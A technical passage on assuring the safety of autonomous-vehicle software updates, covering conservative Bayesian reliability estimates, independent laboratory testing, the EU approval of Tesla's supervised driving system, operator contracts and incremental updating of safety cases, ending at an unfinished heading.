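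This kind of borrowing assumes that the ratio of minor events to serious ones stays the same, but a new detector can change it. Version A might usually notice a pedestrian late and brake hard, causing a near miss. Version B might notice most pedestrians earlier but miss a few completely. If A has 50 near misses and one incident per million miles, and B has 40 near misses and two incidents, then B looks 20% safer by near misses but has twice as many incidents. Bishop's argument has a related gap, since airbags inside the car do little for a pedestrian.

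Takeovers by safety drivers are a poor substitute for incidents as a measure of safety. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Takeovers may become less frequent merely because the drivers trust the car more.

The records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that if a log counts failures without recording which kind each one was, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the log cautiously. Recording the kind takes work because engineers have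 to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, as they do after a takeover.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine the old version's record with a judgement about the update. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises these probabilities as results arrive. A run of tests without failure shifts probability from high rates to low ones.

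The prior is difficult to choose. An assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below the design target", but not a complete curve that gives a probability to every rate. When the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on that curve. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst result.

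Zhao and colleagues first applied the method to a single version. Their assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is 100 times lower than human drivers'. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the human rate, where road tests are least able to detect it. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That takes 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, so when prior evidence is weak, the method requires more miles than the ordinary calculation.

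### When a new version replaces an old one

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to updates in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They considered systems that act on demand, such as software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. Suppose the old system, A, is known to fail on one demand in 1,000, and assessors are 90% sure that its replacement, B, is no worse.

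In the 90% of cases where B is no worse than A, its failure probability is at most 0.001. In the other 10%, the assessors have said nothing about how bad B is, so in the worst case it fails on every demand. If c is their confidence that B is no worse and p is A's failure probability, the worst case for B is

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.1009

By this calculation, B could fail on one demand in ten, about 100 times as often as A. Nearly all of that probability comes from the assessors' doubt about the change. If A were ten times more reliable, B's worst-case failure probability would fall only to 0.1001, while halving the doubt to 5% would almost halve that probability. To bring it down to twice A's, the assessors would have to be about 99.9% sure of the change.

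A few tests of B help a great deal, because a system that fails on every demand would fail its first test. The table shows the worst case after different numbers of tests without a failure. It uses the formulas of Littlewood and colleagues and adds a 1% doubt about whether A achieves 0.001.

| Confidence that B is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
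| 90% | 0.111 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The worst case never falls below 0.001, however many tests B passes, because the assessors have said only that A probably achieves 0.001 and that B is probably no worse. They could justify a lower figure if they had reason to think that A might contain no faults at all. That is conceivable for a short shutdown program but not for a neural network that already misses some pedestrians.

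For cars, the required failure rates are so low that the tests take much longer. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that version B is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. If the assessor is only 99% confident of that, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 500-car fleet would take 19 weeks to cover the shorter distance and more than three years to cover the longer one.

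The 170 million miles is more than version A needed, even though A started with no record. This is because A's assessment began with 90% confidence in a demanding design target, while version B's began only with the belief that it was probably no worse than A. An assessor who has direct evidence about B's design should therefore use that evidence as well as the comparison with A.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

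Few engineers would accept that these worst cases describe a real update. The figure of 0.1009 assumes that if B is worse than A at all, it never works. The mileage example makes an even stranger assumption, that if A turns out to be extremely safe, B must be just bad enough to miss the requirement. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this, since experience would not normally support it. Littlewood and colleagues also accept that their estimates may sometimes be too conservative to use directly in a safety case.

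They reply that the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule these possibilities out. An assessor who finds them absurd should say why, and add the missing belief with evidence for it. Suppose engineers can show that even a disappointing B would fail on at most 1% of demands, perhaps because an independent backup catches the rest. The worst case then falls from 0.1009 to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019. Engineers can use the calculation to see which extra evidence would help most.

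Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the probabilities worked out for A's failure rate as the prior for B is optimistic, even when the update is certainly an improvement and the shortcut therefore seems cautious. An improvement may turn a terrible system, which tests would quickly expose, into a mediocre one that passes many of them, so a clean test record rules out less than the assessor supposes. In one of their examples, after 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst case for B is about three times the figure that the shortcut gives.

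The reply is logically convincing, but the assessor still needs a figure for how likely the new system is to be no worse than the old one, and developers rarely have one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified that belief. The method is therefore most useful for checking other calculations. If a developer's more optimistic method agrees with it only when the assessor is 99.9% sure that the update is no worse, the assessor can ask what evidence supports the 99.9%. Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever statement of belief gives the most favourable answer.

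### Evidence that justifies more borrowing

A developer's history of similar updates is one source of confidence in a new one. The rule of three applies to updates as well as miles. If none of 60 comparable updates made the car less safe, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such updates do. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 updates. If one update did make the car less safe, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, the 5% limit takes about 95 updates instead of 60. The developer must also be able to tell which updates made the car less safe, and many will have been in service too briefly for anyone to know.

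How much the old record counts also depends on the type of change. Salako and colleagues describe a replacement built by better methods than the original. The better methods support the belief that such replacements are usually better, but a particular one may be an unusually poor product of a good process. Repairing a known defect is a more direct reason to expect improvement, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The strongest reason comes from adding a safety monitor that works independently of the old system and can stop the machine by itself. Barring a design error, the new system fails dangerously only in situations where the old one would also have failed.

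Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, define "unconditional improvement" as the belief that the new version, B, is probably no worse than the old version, A, however safe A turns out to be. Under the weaker belief that Zhao and colleagues used, a very long clean record for A eventually counts against B, because that belief allows for the strange case in which A is excellent and B just misses the requirement. Under unconditional improvement, a longer clean record for A never reduces confidence in B.

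With no experience of version B, the guaranteed confidence in its safety cannot exceed the confidence in the change. An assessor who is 90% sure of the change and wants 95% confidence in B therefore still has to test B. Using Zhao and colleagues' figures for deaths, the formula gives about 69 million miles of testing, however far version A has driven. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise find that the old record helps most while experience of the new version is still limited.

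Version B's retrained detector replaces the old one, so it gives only the weaker kind of support. The developer could strengthen the case by running both detectors and making the car respond when either one finds a person. In the earlier comparison of 10,000 images, the old detector missed 600 people and the new one missed 450, but only 300 were missed by both. Version A would also have missed everyone the pair misses, so the developer could claim unconditional improvement for missed people. However, the pair would produce both detectors' false alarms and take more computing time, so the developer could not make the same claim for needless braking or the total incident rate.

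The same reasoning applies when the conditions change but the software does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On that basis, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves applying this model to software updates for later work.

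Such a judgement about conditions can be wrong. Engineers reused the inertial platform (the unit that tracks a rocket's motion) from Ariane 4 in Ariane 5, believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a well-known case where such a belief was mistaken. An operator that wants to send its cars out in snow for the first time can't even plausibly claim that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. In Zhao and colleagues' example, if the assessor is no more than 10% confident that the new situation is as safe as the old one, the method guarantees no confidence at all, however many miles version A has driven in good weather.

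## How an operator requests a test

When neither the old record nor the developer's own results is enough, an operator can ask someone else to test the new version. A laboratory can test it and report the results, but a good report does not make the car legal to use on the road. An authority can grant that permission, though usually only the manufacturer may apply for it. An operator that buys its cars will therefore often commission a test privately and leave the application for approval to the manufacturer.

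### From the first meeting to the appeal

The operator, developer and assessor should meet before anyone fills in a form. They need to agree on what they want to learn from the test, confirm that the assessor has the track, equipment and staff for it, and estimate how long it will take. The schedule can slip. In November 2025 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, said it expected Tesla to demonstrate in February 2026 that its supervised driving system met the required standards. RDW approved the system on 10 April.

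After the meeting, the operator submits an application with a file describing the new version. The assessor checks the file and writes a test plan with pass marks, which all parties sign before testing starts. The developer should comment on the plan, because it may know, for example, that its radar does not register a certain type of dummy. But the assessor should take the pass marks from a standard or from the operator's requirements, and keep the exact scenarios to itself.

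The assessor then needs a car running the exact release, its logs, the simulator that produced the developer's results, and an engineer who can explain them. The assessor compares checksums when the car arrives and again after the last run, and switches off remote updates in between. Otherwise the developer could repair a fault during testing, and the results would cover two different releases.

An assessor can run the tests itself or watch the developer run them (witnessed testing). EU law has separate categories of technical service for the two. Witnessed testing costs less because the developer already has the track and instruments, but the witness should choose the runs and copy the data directly from the car. RDW combined its own tests with checks on Tesla's. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over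 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads. It also checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

The report should list every run, including those the testers abandoned, and every departure from the plan. The developer may correct errors of fact in a draft but should have no say over the findings. The operator or the authority then accepts the release, accepts it with conditions or refuses it. RDW approved Tesla's system on the condition that Tesla report on it every month instead of every year.

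The applicant should be able to appeal if the assessor made a mistake, such as testing the wrong release or placing a dummy in the wrong lane. Objecting to a pass mark that all parties signed is not a good reason to appeal. In the EU, an authority that refuses type approval must give its reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. A private contract can name a second laboratory to settle disputes. It should also require the applicant to disclose earlier failed tests, so that it can't try one laboratory after another until a release passes.

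### What the file contains

The file first identifies the exact version, including its model weights, maps and settings, because two products with the same name can be quite different. RDW warns that Tesla's software in Europe and the United States differs in version and function, so American results do not show how the European system performs.

To summarize the changes, the operator should compare the two version lists and include the change impact analysis. The file also defines the operating domain and names the standard the applicant claims to meet, with any exemptions. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements under the UN rule for driver assistance systems, Regulation No. 171, and under an exemption procedure. If no standard covers the system, the operator can use limits like those it agreed with the developer for version B.

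Earlier results need enough detail for the assessor to judge whether they are fair. Tesla sent European regulators a study comparing cars that its own engineers drove using the system with Teslas that ordinary owners drove. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the study for Reuters found that it covered too few miles to compare crash rates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla instead used measures such as hard braking, honking and how often drivers signalled. The researchers considered honking and signalling poor indicators of crash danger, and said the link between hard braking and crashes was not well established. Using trained drivers was also a problem, because an engineer who knows the system's weaknesses may step in sooner than a customer would.

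A list of known faults helps an assessor decide where to test, though developers may be reluctant to provide one. Tesla's owner's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres and that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp bends. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), used these warnings when it examined whether drivers could take back the steering in time and how the car would overtake on winding highways.

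### A request for version B

The operator of the 500 cars wants an independent laboratory to test version B before it replaces version A. This request and its timetable are invented.

| Item | Entry in the request |
|---|---|
| Version | Release B, with checksums for code, detector weights, maps and settings; release A for comparison |
| Changes | Retrained object detector; new behaviour at road works |
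| Operating domain | Streets of one city at up to 45 mph, day and night, no snow |
| Standard claimed | The limits for version B agreed by the operator and developer |
| Earlier results | Detector finds 95.5% of people in 10,000 images, against 94% for release A |
| Known faults | Detector finds about 89% of children, against 92.5% for release A; late braking in 12 simulated drives |
| Questions | Does B detect children in time? Does it still stop for school buses, red lights, closed lanes and floods, and slow down near schools? |

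Answering the first question takes a lot of data. Version A detects children late in 8 of every 1,000 encounters, and version B has to be measurably better. If version B's true rate is 6 in 1,000, the laboratory needs about 11,000 encounters for an 80% chance of showing the improvement. No laboratory could stage that many on a track, but the operator's cars drive 1 million miles a week and can record real encounters. Since the cameras have not changed, the laboratory can replay the recordings through the new detector. The operator must keep these recordings from the developer, because the developer might train on them.

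For the second question, the laboratory chooses 60 of the developer's simulated runs, 12 for each behaviour, and repeats them on a track. If the car passes them all, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the car would fail no more than about 5% of such runs. That is a weak result for a behaviour as serious as passing a school bus, so the laboratory uses the track runs mainly to check the developer's 2,000 simulated runs.

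| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The parties meet, and the operator sets aside recordings |
| 2–3 | The operator submits the file, and the laboratory checks it |
| 4 | The parties sign the plan and pass marks |
| 5 | The developer delivers release B, and the laboratory compares checksums |
| 6–8 | The laboratory tests the detector, reviews the simulations and runs the track tests |
| 9 | The developer has five working days to correct errors of fact in the draft report |
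| 10 | The laboratory issues its report |
| 11–12 | The operator decides, or one side appeals and the laboratory repeats the disputed runs |

About one preventable incident happens at road works every four weeks, so three could happen during these 12 weeks unless the operator keeps its cars away from road works or takes that change first. A developer that releases software every four weeks will also have three newer releases by the time the operator decides. The parties should therefore agree at the first meeting that the developer will keep version B available and add only urgent repairs to it. Each repair would need its own impact analysis.

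### Comparing the official routes

The table compares the main ways to get an official test, assessment or permission for an autonomous system. The California entry describes rules the state proposed in April 2025.

| Route | Who may apply | Who tests | Standard | Time | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | Manufacturer | Authority or technical service | Vehicle regulations, or equivalent safety for new technology | Over 18 months for Tesla's system | Extension or new approval if the update affects the old one |
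| AV STEP (US proposal) | Manufacturer, developer, system integrator or fleet operator | Applicant; an independent body assesses the safety case | No set level of driving performance | No track record | Update reports and a process for amending the terms |
| California driverless testing permit | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Permit conditions | Longer if the change needs substantive review | Permit modification for listed changes |
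| EU AI Act sandbox | Provider, possibly with a deployer | Provider, under an authority's supervision | Agreed plan and the Act's requirements | Three months for a decision on entry | By agreement with the authority |
| EU AI Act real-world test | Provider of certain high-risk systems | Provider | Test plan sent to the authority | Up to six months, extendable once | The plan must allow for it |
| US military test range | Defence programme, or a company under contract | Military testers or the company | Programme or contract requirements | Depends on range bookings | Further tests for a modified weapon |

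Among the civilian routes, only type approval normally involves testing by an outside body before the product is sold. A manufacturer may apply for approval of a given type in only one EU country, but it can choose which one.

AV STEP is a voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025. Applicants would describe where and how their cars operate, how they obey traffic law, what they do when the system fails, and how the company handles data. An independent body would assess the safety case. NHTSA would then agree terms with the applicant, who would have to report regularly and after certain events. Step 1 is for cars with trained staff who can intervene, and Step 2 is for cars without them.

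Acceptance into the proposed program would show that the company had followed documented engineering processes and had the resources to deal with safety concerns. According to NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), acceptance would not be an assurance of safety or a validation of the technology. An operator could not advertise it as having passed a test. NHTSA took comments on the proposed rule until 17 March 2025, but operators cannot apply until the agency makes the rule final. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also opened a docket, or public file, for guidance. Guidance can describe the evidence the regulator would like to see, but it does not normally create a right to a test.

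California requires permits for driverless cars on its public roads. Under the proposed rules, a new or renewed driverless testing permit costs $3,600, and modifying one costs $70. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* lists the changes that require a permit modification, such as a new area, a new type of road, different operating hours or an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. Changes to the operating domain or vehicle platform get a substantive review, while a new address counts as a basic update.

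A retrained detector is not on that list. The application form would ask for the software version so that the department can track risks by version, but a new version could be a much larger change than new operating hours and still not need a modification. An operator should check the list and the fees against the current rules before relying on them.

The AI Act's testing routes are more useful for software agents than for driverless cars. In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. An employer that uses an agent to rank job applications could join the provider's request to enter a sandbox but could not apply alone. The provider could also test the agent on real applications outside a sandbox, normally with the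 applicants' informed consent. The Act as passed required every EU country to have at least one sandbox by August 2026, so a provider should first check whether its country has opened one.

Military ranges have space and equipment that few civilian laboratories can match, such as closed airspace for testing drones. US law lets companies use these ranges under contract if they pay the direct costs. For example, a drone operator could book one to test an update in high winds. The operator would have to bring its own pass criteria, because range staff do not certify civilian products.

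### How one authority's test travels

Tesla's European approval is an example of other countries relying on one authority's work. Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer, brake and change speed without the driver's hands on the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and remains responsible.

Existing rules did not allow some functions of Tesla's system, so the company used a procedure for new technology. Under this procedure, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. RDW's approval was valid only in the Netherlands at first. Other EU countries could recognise it, and a committee of all 27 member states would later vote on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

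Sweden's first objection was that the driver could set the system to travel up to 50% above the speed limit it detected. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended rejecting the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal (2026). A track test could not settle this objection, because whether a car should help its driver to speed is a question of policy. EVwire, a trade newsletter, reports that Sweden's infrastructure minister later said the government's ambition was EU-wide approval, provided that evaluations came first.

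Finland accepted much of the Dutch work and concentrated on its own roads. Traficom examined slippery surfaces, sudden mistakes at higher speeds, overtaking on highways with bends and hills, and the effects of wear on older cars. It did not require an inspection of each unmodified car that received the system, because RDW had already assessed cars with it. This division of work is sensible, but Traficom's account mainly describes reviewing documents and talking with Tesla and RDW. Tesla's own drivers carried out the trial drives in Finland that the account mentions.

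Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November. By then Tesla had changed the speed control so that any setting above the limit returned to zero when the car restarted, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). A week earlier RDW had approved changes Tesla requested, including a cut in the maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%, Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Seven other EU countries had already recognised the approval by early October, when the margin was still 50%. A country that accepts another authority's test therefore needs to know about each later change and how that authority checked it.

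The EU vote on authorising Tesla's assisted driving system is due on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, and rejection would cancel the national approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France had raised some of the strongest concerns and announced in September that it would run its own tests. It now plans to vote in favour and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. The European Commission has confirmed that the system needs further safety changes before EU-wide approval, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

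Traficom says that after a favourable vote, the Commission would have to adapt the general rules, which takes about two years, and that all manufacturers, not only Tesla, could then use the technology.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected early to this way of deciding, warning in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could open the whole EU to the system based on one national approval. The other countries did more than accept the Dutch decision. Pressure from France, Germany and others led Tesla to tighten driver monitoring as well as cut the speed margin. But outsiders still cannot check the test results behind the decision. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed,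 and RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish.

### When the operator does not own the software

A city bus company with driverless shuttles cannot send a new software release to a laboratory unless the developer supplies a copy, and the licence may forbid outside testing. The company therefore needs to settle its testing rights before it buys the shuttles, while it can still choose another supplier.

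The contract should require the developer to give several weeks' notice of each release, with the full version list and the change impact analysis. The contract should also allow a laboratory to test the release and read the logs. The bus company should own the recordings from its shuttles, or at least be able to withhold some of them from the developer, because they may be its only test data that the developer has not seen.

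The company also needs the right to keep the old release until the test ends. Otherwise the shuttles may receive the update while the laboratory is still testing it. This right has limits, because the old release may contain a security flaw or depend on a server that the developer is about to change. The contract could let the developer install urgent repairs immediately if it explains them and changes nothing else.

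Finally, the contract should specify who pays for the tests and who may see the results. The operator could reasonably pay for the first test and the developer for repeats after a failure. The operator must be free to send the report to the regulator without the developer's consent, because otherwise the developer could suppress the most important reports.

Developers can fairly object that their engineers would do little else if 50 bus companies each demanded their own test of every release. The operators could instead share one test of the common software, and each could add a few runs on its own routes. The contract could also limit outside tests to system-wide and full updates, and to updates that follow a serious incident.

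A small operator may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, so it matters whether the law provides them. None of the routes in the table gives a civilian operator the right to have an update tested if the developer objects. AV STEP comes closest, since fleet operators could apply directly. But an operator would still need the developer's safety case, and NHTSA would judge the application without committing to test the car.

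EU law lets a vehicle's owner apply for individual approval, a route used mainly for imports and one-off vehicles. The owner would still need the developer's technical documents, and approval of one shuttle would not cover another. Under the AI Act, deployers must receive instructions for use that include information on accuracy and known risks, but the Act does not entitle them to an independent test.

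The US military has a stronger position as a customer than civilian operators do. By law, a major weapons programme must complete operational tests before full-rate production, and the contractor's staff generally cannot take part except in roles they would have in combat. Legislators could help civilian operators by adopting the principle that the buyer's testers decide whether the product works. A practical version for driverless vehicles might entitle operators to the version list, one shared independent test of each system-wide update, and a reasonable period to refuse the update.

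### Who pays the assessor

Applicants usually pay for their own assessment, and a manufacturer can take its next application to another country, so a laboratory or authority has a reason to keep applicants satisfied. Tesla balked at a bill of €365,000 for the Dutch review, as Lambert reported in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (2026). If that bill covered all 3,000 hours of testing, the rate was about €120 an hour, which is modest for a test track and engineers.

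Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the terms and methods of testing. Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the emails and raised concerns about RDW's impartiality, because its staff often wrote of "shared" or "mutual" objectives. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of assessment and does not compromise its independence.

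The emails do not show that RDW gave Tesla a pass on a test it had failed. A regulator also has to discuss methods with the developer to some extent, because it cannot test an unfamiliar system without the developer's help. The concern is serious mainly because the results are confidential and other authorities rely on them. Publishing the test plan, the pass marks and a summary of the results would let outsiders judge whether the discussions had weakened the test. Under AV STEP, NHTSA would publish much of each application, and the proposal includes disclosures about the reliability and credibility of the independent assessment.

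Another remedy is to separate payment from the choice of assessor. Manufacturers could pay into a common fund, and the authority could assign a qualified laboratory to each application. The laboratory would then have less reason to please the applicant. But a laboratory chosen by rotation may know little about the system, so the authority would need to match laboratories to the technology they assess. A second authority could also repeat a small random sample of the tests, which costs much less than repeating them all.

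### Too few laboratories

RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. Finland grants about 350 approvals or changes for components and 70 for complete vehicles, according to Traficom's *Type-approvals granted and recognised by Finland*. An authority as small as Traficom cannot be expected to repeat an 18-month review for the roughly 6,500 Finnish cars that could use Tesla's system.

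Frequent updates make the shortage worse. Suppose a laboratory can run four tests at a time, each taking 12 weeks like the one for version B, so that it completes about 17 a year. Ten developers that each release software every four weeks would produce 130 releases a year. Even if only one release in five needed a system-wide test, the laboratory would receive 26 requests for 17 places.

Building more tracks would help, but experienced staff may be harder to find than land. An authority can save staff time by carrying over results for unchanged parts, witnessing routine tests at the developer's site, and using its own track for the most serious or disputed questions. Developers with regular releases could book test periods in advance, but the laboratory should then keep some places free for repairs and for small operators, or the largest companies would fill the calendar.

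### Tests that leak

A developer can learn a held-back test scenario from the car's recordings, which many autonomous vehicles upload to the developer's servers. The scenario may stop being secret an hour after the first run. The laboratory should disconnect the car if it can drive safely without the connection. If it can't, for instance because remote staff have to help when it gets stuck, the laboratory should treat the scenario as known and use a different one for the next release.

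Software may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen had programmed the diesel cars in the 2015 emissions scandal to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their pollution only during them. A driverless car may be able to detect a test from its location, because its maps may label the test track. A developer that has practised for months on one track may also have unintentionally tuned the car to that track's kerbs and markings. Assessors can include runs on ordinary roads that they choose on the day, and compare the car's behaviour there with its behaviour on the track.

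### Tests designed for cars with drivers

Fixed track tests suit driver assistance better than driverless cars. A tester can check that a car brakes for a dummy and warns a driver who looks away. If the car later meets something the tests left out, the driver may still prevent a crash. Jukka Juhola, a specialist at Traficom, described the driver's monitoring and intervention as the Tesla system's "primary means of risk management".

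This limits what the Dutch record can prove. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system available by the time it published its explanation, "without any relevant incidents". If "relevant" means serious, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one serious incident per 8 million kilometres. But that limit applies to the software and an attentive driver together, and the software alone might have had many incidents over that distance.

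A driverless car has to handle every situation in its operating domain, including ones the test did not cover. NHTSA concluded in its AV STEP proposal that current methods cannot definitively determine whether a driverless car is safe, and that the data and methods for a performance standard did not yet exist. It therefore proposed an independent assessment of the whole safety case, including how the company is organised and how it runs its fleet.

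Assessing a safety case takes longer than running a track test and relies more on judgement, and two competent assessors may disagree. Track tests are valuable for behaviours with a clear right answer, such as stopping for a school bus. For version B, the operator should ask the laboratory to report the track results separately from its opinion of the safety case, so that 60 successful runs do not make a weak argument look stronger.

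## Revising the safety case and approving the release

The laboratory's report on version B, due in week 10, will cover how well the car detects children and whether it still behaves correctly in five dangerous situations. The safety case contains many other claims, such as those about the brakes, the sensors and the remote staff. Before anyone can approve the release, the developer has to add the new results to the safety case and check that the rest of the argument still holds.

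### Updating the case claim by claim

A developer that releases software every four weeks, too often to rewrite hundreds of claims each time, can link each claim to its evidence and each piece of evidence to the exact component version it describes. After an update, engineers mark the claims whose support the change may have weakened and produce new evidence only for those. They save the updated safety case as a new numbered revision that names the release. They keep the old revision because the operator will need it if the new release fails and the fleet has to return to the previous one.

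*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) uses three marks: "reuse" if the old support still holds, "revise" if it does not, and "recheck" if this is not yet known. The table applies them to three claims from version A's safety case.

| Claim | Support in version A's case | Mark | Work for version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes can slow the car by 7 metres per second squared on a dry road | Track tests | Reuse | Record that the brakes and their software are unchanged |
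| The car detects children in time to stop without braking hard | 8 late detections per 1,000 encounters | Recheck | Test the new detector on new recordings |
| The car keeps out of closed lanes | Two narrower claims: it sees the cones, and it stops or changes lane in time | Revise | Add a claim about warning signs and test all three |

The closed-lane claim needs a revised argument as well as new tests. Suppose version B, unlike version A, reads the warning signs before road works and changes lane before it can see any cones. If it misreads a sign, it could move into the wrong lane. Version A's argument did not have to cover this danger, so engineers must add a claim about it.

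In the method of Murphy and colleagues, marks also pass upward, so a claim takes the weakest mark among its narrower claims and the reasoning that joins them. "Revise" is the weakest mark, followed by "recheck". The top claim, that version B poses no unreasonable risk in this city, is therefore marked "revise", and the release is held up, until the claim about warning signs has support. The brake tests don't have to be repeated.

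The laboratory's results settle the claim about children. If the laboratory finds 66 late detections in 11,000 encounters, the rate is 6 per 1,000 and the upper end of the confidence range is about 7.4. That is below the limit of 8, so the claim holds. If it finds 77, the rate is 7 per 1,000. That still looks better than version A's rate, but the upper end of the range is about 8.5, so version B does not meet the limit.

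*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that evidence have timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions, and that developers keep logs of release approvals. An assessor can then see which results the decision-makers had when they approved a release. The developer may also have to revise the case even when the software has not changed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* lists new laws, standards and best practices as possible reasons, although the main reason is still evidence from the field.

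### What researchers have automated

Maintaining a safety case is still mostly manual work, but Murphy and colleagues have built a tool that does part of it. The tool first works down from the top claim, checking whether each step of the argument still makes sense for the changed system. It then works up from the evidence and passes the marks to the claims above. It can check only arguments built from formal templates, so if an engineer wrote a step by hand, the tool marks that step and everything below it "recheck".

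The researchers tried the tool on a family of medical infusion pumps with 20 valid combinations of features. An update changed the display and added programmable infusion, raising the number of combinations to 25. The analysis showed that the safety case's support for existing pumps without a display remained valid, while some evidence for those with a display needed rechecking. The programmable pumps needed a new claim about a new alarm. A manufacturer could use this result to release an update for unaffected models first. However, the researchers wrote the partial safety case themselves to demonstrate the method, and they say the method still needs testing with engineers in industry.

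*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects the safety case to mathematical checks of a system's design. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage site, slows when radiation rises and halts when the radiation reaches a critical level. One program calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties being checked, a plug-in repeats the calculation and rebuilds the matching part of the safety case.

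Their full framework would also sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after an update, and rank the repairs by cost and importance to safety. Once engineers had supplied new evidence for a claim, it would get a new version number. So far the researchers have built only the design stage, and they still link the results of a second checking program by hand. They leave learned components to later work.

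Version B's detector would still need a new test under either method. Engineers can work out which old results still hold for a pump by comparing two diagrams of its states, but they cannot do this by comparing two sets of neural network weights. Both methods would therefore mark nearly every claim that depends on the detector as "recheck". The tools would mainly reduce paperwork and make it harder to overlook a claim.

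*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) covers a system made almost entirely of learned parts, Wayve's AV2.0, which uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. The researchers, one of whom works at Wayve, use Assurance 2.0, in which engineers write down possible objections to each claim, called defeaters, and either answer them or accept the remaining risk. They divide the case into requirements, testing and life after deployment, then into 15 stages of work. For each stage they consider people, tools, methods, materials, surroundings and how to measure them all. A complete case would have at least 150 parts, which they record in spreadsheets.

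The paper presents three of these areas, mostly as lists of the documents Wayve would need. For the claim that the testers are competent, for example, it lists their CVs and a report checking them. For managing changes, it lists documented procedures and audit reports. Such documents could show that Wayve has a sound procedure for retesting an update, but not that a particular update passed. Wayve would therefore also need the test results for each release. The researchers plan to generate the diagrams automatically and to develop better numerical measures of confidence.

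### Waymo's twelve criteria

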